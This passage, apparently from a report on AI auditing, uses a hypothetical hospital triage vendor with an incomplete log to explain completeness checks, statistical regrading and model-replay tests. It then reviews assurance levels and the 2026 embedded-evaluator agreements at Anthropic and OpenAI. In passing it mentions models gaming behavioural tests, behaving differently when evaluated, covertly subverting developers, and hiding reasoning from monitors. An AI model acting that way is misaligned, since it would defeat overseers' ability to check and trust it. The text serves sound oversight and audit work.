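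3. Test completeness by matching the request numbers in the vendor's log with those in the client's record.
4. Regrade a random sample. Clinicians grade the answers without seeing the vendor's grades. The sample should include requests missing from the log, so this step has to follow the completeness test.
5. Trace records to events and events to records, by checking log entries against patients and admissions against the log. Matching request numbers is no substitute, because a patient whose details never reached either computer is missing from both lists.
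6. Replay some of the logged requests to check which model answered them.
7. Run fresh tests through the client's connection. Some should be random, and others should target whatever looked suspicious in the earlier steps.
8. Explain every discrepancy.

The second, fifth and sixth steps are easiest at the vendor's office, and the last often requires a return visit. Software can match a million request numbers in minutes, but somebody still has to investigate the exceptions. According to the Federal Register (2024), US regulators amended the rules for auditing company accounts to reduce the risk that auditors who rely on such software issue a report without enough suitable evidence.

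The vendor may be able to explain a discrepancy that looks damning. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors in a draft and keep its objections on record. If the company refuses access without a good reason, they think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

### A vendor that reports 1.0% serious errors

Suppose a group of hospitals buys the triage assistant under a contract that allows serious errors in at most 1.0% of requests. A serious error is a suggestion at least two levels too low. The vendor reports 10,000 serious errors in 1,000,000 logged requests, exactly 1.0%. But the group's gateway, which saved a copy of every request and reply, counted 1,040,000 requests. Matching the two sets of records by request number shows that the gateway's records include every logged request and 40,000 that are missing from the log.

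The auditor draws a random sample from each group, and clinicians regrade them:

| Requests | Number | Regraded | Serious errors found | Rate | Estimated errors in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logged | 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 48 | 1.2% | 12,000 |
| Missing from the log | 40,000 | 500 | 60 | 12% | 4,800 |
| All | 1,040,000 | | | 1.6% | 16,800 |

Because the auditor sampled the missing requests much more heavily, dividing all 108 errors by all 4,500 regraded cases would give a misleading 2.4%. Each group's rate has to count in proportion to its size. If *W* is a group's share of all requests, *p* its measured error rate and *n* the number regraded, the combined rate is

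*W*₁*p*₁ + *W*₂*p*₂ = 0.9615 × 1.2% + 0.0385 × 12% ≈ 1.6%

and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary from one random sample to another, is

√(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) ÷ *n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ *n*₂) ≈ 0.17 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, is roughly 1.3% to 2.0%. The whole interval lies above 1.0%, so the vendor has very probably broken its promise.

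The logged cases alone would not have established this, because the vendor's figure falls inside the Wilson interval for 48 errors in 4,000 (0.9% to 1.6%). Most of the evidence comes from the missing requests, which make up less than 4% of the total but account for about 29% of the estimated errors. Even if the vendor counted its logged errors perfectly, adding the 4,800 would bring the rate to 1.4%.

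If the gateway had saved only a count, the auditor would know that 40,000 requests were missing but not how many of the replies were wrong. With an error rate of 1.2% for the logged requests, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.2%, if none of the missing replies were wrong, to 5.0%, if all of them were. A client that wants its supplier audited should therefore save the replies as well as count them.

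The size of the logged sample matters too. If the clinicians had regraded only 1,000 logged cases and found 12 errors, the combined estimate would still be 1.6%, but the interval would run from just below 1.0% to about 2.3%, so the auditor couldn't rule out that the vendor had kept its promise. Regrading more of the missing requests would barely narrow the interval, because they contribute only about 3% of the variance (the square of the standard error) in this smaller audit. At two minutes a case, one clinician would need 150 hours to regrade the full audit's 4,500 cases, and most of that time should go to the logged requests.

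The auditor can also compare the clinicians' grades with the vendor's own grades for the same 4,000 cases. Suppose the vendor marked 40 cases (1.0%) as serious errors, and the clinicians' 48 (1.2%) include all 40. All eight disagreements favour the vendor, which would happen less than 1% of the time if disagreements were equally likely in either direction. The same difference between two separate samples could easily be luck. The auditor should go through the eight cases with the vendor. Perhaps the vendor closed them before the patients came back.

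### What 200 matching replays add

The auditor next replays 200 of the logged requests on the approved model, and every output falls within the tolerance. By the rule of three, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 1.5% of logged requests, or 15,000, would fail to match. If a replay exposes a substitute model only half the time, the limit on substituted requests doubles to about 3%.

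This bound doesn't cover the 40,000 missing requests. The gateway has copies of what the hospitals sent, but not the hidden instructions that the vendor's application added, so the auditor can't replay those requests faithfully. A match also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since the approved model will repeat its own mistakes.

The estimated error rate doesn't depend on the replays, because the clinicians graded the replies that nurses received, whichever model wrote them. But if the replays indicate that the approved model answered nearly all of last year's logged requests, a fault found in today's fresh tests probably affected last year's patients too.

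### Finding the cause of the gap

Suppose nearly all the missing requests contain long patient notes. At the vendor's office, an engineer finds a routing rule that sends long requests to an overflow server. That server cuts the notes to fit and keeps a separate log, which nobody merged with the main one.

To test this explanation, the auditor writes 200 cases in two versions, one short and one padded with old appointments, and sends both through the hospitals' connection. The assistant makes 2 serious errors on the short versions and 25 on the long ones. The two versions are otherwise identical, so the length of the notes must be causing most of the errors. The auditor needed all three kinds of evidence, because the gateway's record revealed the gap, the visit suggested a cause and the live test confirmed it.

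The overflow log contains 39,400 of the 40,000 requests, which leaves 600 unexplained. The auditor drew the 500 missing cases from the gateway's record rather than from the overflow log, so the estimate already covers these 600. The report can list them as unexplained without changing its conclusion about the error rate.

### When agreement between sources counts

Two sources that agree are stronger evidence than one only if they can fail separately. The likelihood ratio measures this strength as the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

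Suppose an auditor initially thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. Each of two sources would certainly support the claim if it were true, and would have a 10% chance of supporting it if it were false. Support from one source has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, which raises the probability of the claim from 50% to about 91%. If the sources fail independently, the chance that both support a false claim is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so support from both has a likelihood ratio of 100 and raises the probability to about 99%. If one source is a copy of the other, the chance that both support a false claim is still 10%, and the probability stays at about 91%.

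Most pairs of sources are somewhere in between. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from reliability engineering for two checkers that can miss the same fault. If each goes wrong with probability *p* and the correlation between their mistakes is ρ, the chance that both go wrong is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 10% and ρ at 0.5, this is 5.5%. The likelihood ratio for two agreeing sources is then about 18, much closer to the 10 for a single source than to the 100 for two independent ones.

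Adding more sources of the same kind soon stops helping. By their second formula, *n* equally correlated checkers provide as much information as *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two checkers. When ρ is 0.5, adding checkers never provides more information than two independent ones would. They cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly as much information as two independent judges, so using models from different companies doesn't guarantee independence.

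Using different people doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Ghanem and Al-Bander also cite, programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Likewise, two clinicians who have never met may both misjudge the same unusual heart attack.

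Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore grade an audit on three scales, adding which technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the audited system and who could have altered the evidence to their existing scale for who controls the auditor. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. In their model, an internal audit that used a human team, a second agent from the same model family and the provider's logs found only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle have found. They chose the model's probabilities themselves, so this figure is an illustration rather than a measurement of real audits.

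### Two records with one corrupted origin

Suppose the hospitals' registration software enters 1 January 1990 whenever a patient's date of birth is unknown. An unconscious man of about 80 then appears in the patient record as 36. The vendor's application takes the age from that record, so its log has the same mistake. An auditor could compare the patient records with the vendor's log for 1,000 patients and find that they agree every time.

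The regrading could fail in the same way. A clinician who reads that the man is 36 may agree with the assistant that he can wait, so the error rate comes out too low. Regrading more cases wouldn't help. To discover the problem, the auditor has to check some cases against an independent source, such as the form the ambulance crew filled in, or notice how many patients have the same recorded date of birth.

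For each pair of sources, the auditor can ask what single fault would make both wrong in the same way, and trace each figure back to where it was first entered or measured. Information can also lose its independence on the way to the auditor. If the hospitals send their gateway's count through the vendor, the vendor could change it. The PCAOB's *Release No. 2025-004* (2025) describes a rule for this situation in financial audits. When a company gives the auditor electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must learn where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it.

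Agreement between live tests and logs of ordinary use is valuable because the two sources tend to fail for different reasons. Evaluation awareness can distort a test, which is why Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, wants evaluators to have access to a model's internals. Replies to nurses caring for real patients don't have this problem, though the log of them may be incomplete. Disagreement is useful even between sources with a common origin. If the vendor's log gives a patient's age as 36 and the patient record gives 80, something went wrong after the data left the common source.

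### How long a finding lasts

Logs can show whether what an auditor learned on a visit still holds. Suppose the auditor visits the vendor's office in March, sees the hash of the weights on the running servers, and reads the routing rules. From then on, each log entry includes the hash of the weights and the versions of the rules, filter and instructions, and the vendor lodges a root every night. In September, the auditor can check the entries remotely to see whether anything has changed.

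In March the auditor confirmed that the logging software computes the hash from the weights in use and doesn't copy it from a settings file, so the auditor can rely on these entries unless the vendor later rewrites the software. A dishonest vendor could do that secretly, so the auditor still needs unannounced visits or attestation by trusted hardware.

Financial auditors have a similar practice called benchmarking. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard on auditing companies' financial controls, an auditor may conclude that an automated control still works without repeating the previous year's specific tests of it. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) reports that people generally consider three years a suitable interval before retesting such a control, and advises retesting sooner if its configuration changes significantly. It adds that benchmarking may not be available in high-risk areas such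 as revenue.

Three years would be far too long to rely on a single measurement of an AI system's error rate. A program that adds up invoices will keep doing so correctly if nobody changes it, but Owotogbe and colleagues point out that evidence about an AI system can go out of date when its data or conditions of use change.

Not every change should cancel the whole audit, however. For the triage assistant, the auditor might agree on rules like these:

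| Change | Findings that lapse | Findings that can stand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New model weights, including a compressed version | Error rate and group differences | Completeness of the log |
| New instructions, filter or data connection | Error rate and group differences | Identity of the model and completeness of the log |
| New routing rule | The finding that tests reach the model nurses use, and the error rate for rerouted requests | Results for the model tested |
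| New logging software | Completeness of later entries, and metrics computed from them | Findings about the period before the change |
| A children's hospital joins the group | Error rate for the group as a whole | Error rate at the existing hospitals |

A version number won't reveal a gradual change in the patients, so the auditor has to keep measuring. Suppose clinicians regrade 300 logged cases a month and the auditor investigates any month with 8 or more serious errors. At the usual error rate of 1.2%, about 3% of months would produce a false alarm, and the chance of at least one in a year would be roughly one in three. If the rate doubled, the auditor would have a 43% chance of detecting the change in the first month and about an 82% chance within three months.

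Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly its subject changes. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and monitor the system's behaviour automatically and continuously. The researchers acknowledge that there is no agreed threshold for how much an AI system can change before it needs a new audit. If the threshold is too low, every minor update will invalidate the findings, but if it is too high, small updates could add up to a different product without triggering a new audit.

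Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, favour continuous assessment at the companies that develop the most capable models, with extra investigations after serious incidents or important changes. They would accept periodic visits only as an interim arrangement. An audit report should at least give the dates it covers. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March.

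### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers also need to know how thoroughly an auditor investigated, so Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026. The levels apply to audits of frontier AI developers, whose systems are no more than a year behind the best. The triage vendor wouldn't count as a frontier developer, but the company that supplies its model might.

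| Level | Time and access | What the auditor has to assume | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least. Partial access to models' internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records and interviews | The company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, and the areas sampled are typical | $1 million or more |
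| AAL-3, high | Several years. Full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation, several separate audit teams and unannounced inspections | Nobody has an evasion technique unknown to the designers, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Several million dollars a year |

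After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the models tested are the ones in use. This could expose carelessness or selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where each party assumes the other will cheat if it can, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

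The higher levels also cover more of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit of one system can still mislead people about the company, which may be running a riskier model internally. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

They thought AAL-3 at least very difficult in January 2026, and AAL-4 infeasible, for three reasons:

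- Completeness. An auditor would have to be confident that the company had left nothing important out. But somebody can disable a safety feature with a small change, or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.
- Security. The information that would convince an outsider is often the information a company most needs to protect.
- Continuous monitoring. Even a complete picture can be out of date almost immediately, because some changes take effect in an instant.

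They proposed both simple and technical remedies. Vetted auditors inside the company and rewards for whistleblowers could begin with existing methods. More research was needed to account for all of a company's computing power, which would limit the size of any hidden training run, and to make cryptographic proofs efficient enough for the largest models. They thought that, with significant investment, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

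The missing requests were an easier case because the hospitals had their own record of every request. No client has a comparable record of a model that a developer trains and uses only internally. An auditor can therefore reach a firm conclusion about one client's service long before anyone can do so for a whole AI company.

### Later use and criticism

The two investigations of 2026 don't match any of these levels exactly. METR's stay at Anthropic comes closest to AAL-2, but METR studied the speed of research rather than the company's safety practices as a whole. The investigators at OpenAI read internal transcripts that an AAL-1 auditor might never see, but they had less time than even AAL-1 calls for. A single level would hide these differences, so a report should describe the investigators' access and time separately.

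Charnock and colleagues criticise earlier papers, including the one that proposed the AALs, for recommending on-site work without explaining what it should involve. They suggest starting with how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits those agents to do and whether its models behave as intended.

In comparing earlier proposals, Ghanem and Al-Bander credit work on frontier AI auditors with partly grading the auditor's independence, but not with addressing shared technical components or evidence that outsiders can verify. This seems too harsh on AAL-4, which calls for hardware attestation and teams with no shared dependencies. The criticism is fairer to AAL-1, where the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust.

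Who pays the auditor is another concern. Scholl's *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* compares proposed markets for licensed AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crash. Banks paid the agencies and could go elsewhere if an agency wouldn't give the top rating. Scholl doesn't discuss the AALs, but they require funding from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above. The lower two levels, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for now, would therefore be more exposed to this problem.

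The proposal also needs organisations to carry it out. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says that AVERI, a new think tank, plans to run pilot audits but isn't trying to become the auditor itself.

A more recent objection is that an auditor may interview the right people and find that they don't understand the system. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, say the AALs have the broadest audit scope they know of, but point out that neither the AALs nor any other scheme tests whether staff understand what they are building. They cite Anthropic's report that by August 2026 its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work, where "led" means that the AI did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result.

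Under one proposal, auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who have to explain it without help from AI. If nobody on the team understands an important part, work on that part stops until someone does. This would help with the triage assistant too. An engineer can truthfully describe what the logging software is supposed to do without knowing what it actually does, especially if an AI wrote it. The auditor may then need to test every route a request can take.

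## Access agreements between auditors and AI companies

An auditor can test every route through the assistant only if the vendor allows it. Unless the law gives the auditor a right of access, a contract determines what the auditor can see, whom it can question and what it can publish.

The wording of an access agreement matters even when both sides behave well. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential information, and METR didn't change any conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

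Auditors might examine ten vendors under terms that let each vendor block publication, and reach unfavourable conclusions about three. If those three vendors block their reports, the public sees only the other seven, which are all honest and favourable.

### The 2026 agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge in response, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Reuters reports, in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, that both companies then sought significant control in negotiations over what outsiders could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open.

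In October Anthropic described three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under this tier. In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds employee-like access. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR staff have this access, with company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

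OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Goodfire, which studies models' internal calculations, will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, have more specific terms. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives many of Apollo's terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the lab's own terms.

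| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team and stay | Six people, longer-term | Six people, four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Staff it can question | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
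| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Items OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | Anything outside the agreed list, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories defined in advance | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

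OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible assessors but thinks the company is retreating from the promise. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase, and the two organizations plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027.

### Scope, data and staff

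A clear scope clause prevents a company from presenting a narrow audit as a broad one. If the triage vendor's agreement covers only "the triage model", the auditor may never see the overflow server that cut patients' notes short.

An audit's scope can also be so vague that no finding could contradict the company. Apollo's agreement avoids this by naming four claims to assess. One is that models have not attempted subversion, meaning covert action against their developers' intentions, while in use inside OpenAI. Apollo could find that claim false. But the agreement limits Apollo's access to specific models and periods, so Apollo might miss an attempt by another model or at another time.

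OpenAI acknowledged that the scope of METR's work there would be narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI over copyright. But METR would set its own priorities within the chosen training run and revise its searches as it learned more, so it could follow up unexpected findings.

An access agreement should specify who selects the data, to prevent the company from supplying a flattering sample. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data from Apollo merely because it might look bad. This promise is useful but hard to check, because Apollo can't inspect a withheld file to find out whether security was the real reason. Both sides could appoint an engineer or lawyer to look at disputed files and confirm the reason without passing on the contents.

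It matters which staff the auditor interviews, because only a few people may know about a fault. Suppose 30 people work on the triage assistant and three of them know about the overflow server. If the auditor interviews ten people at random, there is a 72% chance of including at least one of the three. If the vendor chooses the ten, the chance could be zero, even if it simply picks the most senior people and isn't trying to hide anything.

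Much of the criticism of OpenAI's agreements concerns a clause about employees who aren't on the approved list. If one of them contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). These employees therefore can't discuss a concern in depth with Apollo without OpenAI finding out. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show what engineers thought of a fault when they found it, before anyone had prepared an explanation for an auditor.

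OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company's caution is understandable, because an engineer may not know which details are secret, and years of messages could contain customers' data or legal advice.

Anthropic handles the same problem by restricting which subjects METR can learn about rather than which employees it can talk to. METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture, but employees can otherwise speak to its team as they would to a colleague working on risk. This seems better for an auditor, since a worried engineer can approach METR directly and METR knows which subjects are excluded.

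Evaluators who are barred from asking about a model's architecture might miss a design change that makes the model harder to monitor, such as one that lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that disputes arise because information that companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's embedded team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Such screening protects secrets, but a company could use it to keep out a capable critic. A contract that required a written reason for each rejection and let the auditor publish the number of rejections would make this harder.

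### Length of stay and requests for more

A minimum length of stay prevents a company from ending an audit before the auditor can complete any part of it. If triage patients need 30 days of follow-up, an auditor who stays six weeks can complete the follow-up only for patients who arrive in the first 12 days. An auditor who stays four months can complete it for patients who arrive in about the first three months. Six weeks is more reasonable for Transluce's task, which will mostly involve examining existing tests, documents and transcripts.

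A right to ask for more data prevents the company from settling what evidence the auditor will get before the auditor knows what it needs. Like the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If the triage auditor asks for the overflow server's logs and the vendor refuses, citing security, the report should include the request, the refusal and the stated reason. The hospital then knows that the measured error rate may not apply to patients with long notes. Without that record, it may assume that the auditor found no problem with the server. Publishing refusals also gives the vendor more reason to agree to requests. The report will still omit any records that the auditor didn't know to ask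 for.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

Rules on payment are meant to stop auditors from profiting from favourable findings. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn that many assessors are small and could easily come to depend on one AI company's contracts. Some qualified people have worked for AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope for a job at the company they are assessing. Koivula and Tlaie cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and overlooked signs of fraud there.

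Anthropic's partnership with the consultancy Accenture raises a similar concern. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

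On the day of that announcement, 18 September, more than 100 researchers and other specialists published an open letter through the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. The Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern their embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that evaluators should not accept any reward that depends on their findings.

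Accenture's use of Claude Code appears to break the condition about other business. Its fee for the evaluations could still satisfy the condition about rewards, if Anthropic pays the same amount whatever Accenture finds. Even then, Accenture might soften its findings to keep the contract. Under Anthropic's own criteria, published in October, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might argue that it is too large to depend on any one client, but it also helps businesses deploy AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with a leading supplier.

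METR takes no payment for its assessments. Donations fund most of its work, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, AI companies give it free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Transluce is working at OpenAI without pay, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Free tokens for other research seem more troubling than equipment needed for the audit, because an evaluator that annoys the company could lose a continuing benefit.

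Unpaid evaluators also depend on companies for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. WUSF's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies, with no uniform rules to correct it.

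Goodfire's position is less clear. The main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an assessor whose main job is to help the company improve its models has a different role from one who reports to the public.

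### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The AI Evaluator Forum also publishes a standard called AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce will use the standard in its final report to document the conditions under which it worked at OpenAI. If evaluators report their terms against the same standard, readers can compare audits without finding and interpreting the contracts.

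The standard's rules on independence have attracted criticism. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that they leave several ways for a biased evaluator to qualify:

- The check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers.
- An evaluator must disclose that a competitor of the audited company owns part of it, but the standard doesn't expressly forbid the competitor from controlling it.
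- The rules are too lenient about ties to family, friends and colleagues.
- An evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.
- An evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope that it will invite the evaluator back.

Bak-Coleman imagines a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation organisation with money from the charity of their father, who has also invested in the company. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at the company at four times his salary, with new shares. The example is exaggerated, but it shows how several ties could combine to influence an evaluator.

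The Forum could close most of these gaps by requiring more disclosure and a waiting period between jobs. METR's ban on donations from AI companies' employees partly addresses the donor problem, though it wouldn't cover an outside investor. Evaluators' hope of being invited back is harder to remove. Disclosure wouldn't help much, because any evaluator the company chooses has the same incentive. Someone other than the company would have to choose the evaluator.

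### Publication, redaction and disputes

A publication clause stops a company from suppressing an unfavourable report, but the company could still redact the unfavourable findings unless the agreement also limits redactions. The agreement has to define permitted redactions narrowly. Almost everything an auditor learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to redact "non-public information" could cover nearly all the evidence.

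Anthropic had the right to cut material from METR's study of AI-accelerated research, and it made extensive cuts. Under the October agreement for embedded evaluators, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. These terms are stronger, but how much evidence the public sees will depend on how Anthropic applies the categories.

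OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information in Transluce's report, and Transluce can say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This restriction protects unreleased products, but a company's most capable and riskiest model may be one it hasn't released. Anthropic, by contrast, let METR publish an estimate that drew on its internal-only models.

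Mowshowitz quotes an unusual rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents careless or mistaken remarks from becoming published findings, but OpenAI might also decline to confirm a remark that is true and embarrassing. Apollo can then report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the employee said.

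When an evaluator can publish its conclusions but not its evidence, readers have to trust its judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't good enough for the risk of losing control of AI. There is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on behavioural tests because its training taught it to game them. Two competent evaluators could therefore disagree about the same evidence, and outsiders who can't see that evidence can't tell who is right or develop better standards. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.

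Anthropic defends its redactions on the grounds that the missing details could help other companies speed up, which is a serious reply to this argument. A partial solution would be to show the full evidence to a second evaluator and let it publish whether it agrees with the first. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to embed several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ.

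A dispute procedure lets auditors appeal a refused request to someone other than the person who refused it. Transluce must first take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so it can see whether OpenAI removed something important from the public report. But because the committee is part of the foundation's board, it is less independent than an outside arbitrator.

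A hospital could name an arbitrator and set deadlines in its contract with the triage vendor. If the vendor had 15 working days to object to a passage and the arbitrator had another ten to decide, the dispute could delay the report by at most about five weeks. Without deadlines, the vendor could keep objecting until it had replaced the assistant and the findings were out of date.

### Answering questions without exposing the data

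Evaluators can reduce a company's fear of leaks through their own procedures. METR (2026) assigns what it learns to six levels of confidentiality, from public information to secrets it keeps from most of its own staff. But as OpenMined points out in *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, it is hard to control what people do with information once they have it. OpenMined proposes software called PySyft that would let auditors get answers without receiving the underlying data.

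The older method is to have researchers work in a supervised room. At the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, approved researchers leave their electronic devices outside and analyse sensitive data on a secure computer. They submit their code, and a member of staff reviews it, runs it and sends them the output later. This protects the data well, but researchers have to travel, and staff have to check each project.

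A company can instead provide an API, an interface through which outside software can request particular information. An API can serve many auditors cheaply if they all ask similar questions, but the company's engineers have to extend it whenever someone wants to ask something new. OpenMined's method lets auditors write their own questions. With the triage vendor, it would work like this:

1. The vendor loads its log onto a server, along with a mock copy that has the same columns but invented patients.
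2. The auditor downloads the mock copy and uses it to write and test a program, such as one that counts timed-out requests by age group.
3. The auditor submits the program, and the vendor reads it to see what it would reveal.
4. If the vendor approves, the server runs the program on the real log and the auditor downloads only the result.

The vendor has to consider requests together as well as separately. One program might count the patients over 90 for whom nurses overrode the system's suggestions, and another might count the same group without those who arrived on 3 March. If the answers are 37 and 36, the auditor has learned that nurses overrode suggestions for one patient over 90 who arrived that day, which might be enough to identify the person.

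Under this method, the vendor can still reject a question because the answer would be embarrassing, so the auditor still needs the right to publish refusals. The vendor could also load an incomplete or altered log, so the auditor still has to check the log against the lodged roots and the hospitals' own records.

Some questions require data from several organisations. To find out how often the assistant underrates heart attacks, an auditor would have to combine the vendor's log with diagnoses from all 40 of its client hospitals. The vendor and hospitals could send their data to an intermediary, but OpenMined argues that it becomes harder to find one that everybody trusts as more organisations take part. A secure enclave could replace the intermediary. Each hospital would check the enclave's attestation before uploading its encrypted data. The enclave would run only programs approved by every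 organisation whose data they used, and would release only the answer.

Any of the 41 organisations involved could block a question. OpenMined notes that if some of them don't trust the enclave, software methods called secure multi-party computation can serve the same purpose.

These methods work best when the auditor already knows what to ask. An auditor who had seen only the mock log would have no reason to write a program about the overflow server, because that server stored its records elsewhere.

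## Legal rights to enter, inspect and obtain logs

If the triage vendor refuses to hand over the overflow server's log, the next step depends on whether the auditor's right to it comes from the client's contract, a law that requires the audit, or a regulator's power to inspect.

| Source of access | Who can use it | What can follow a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
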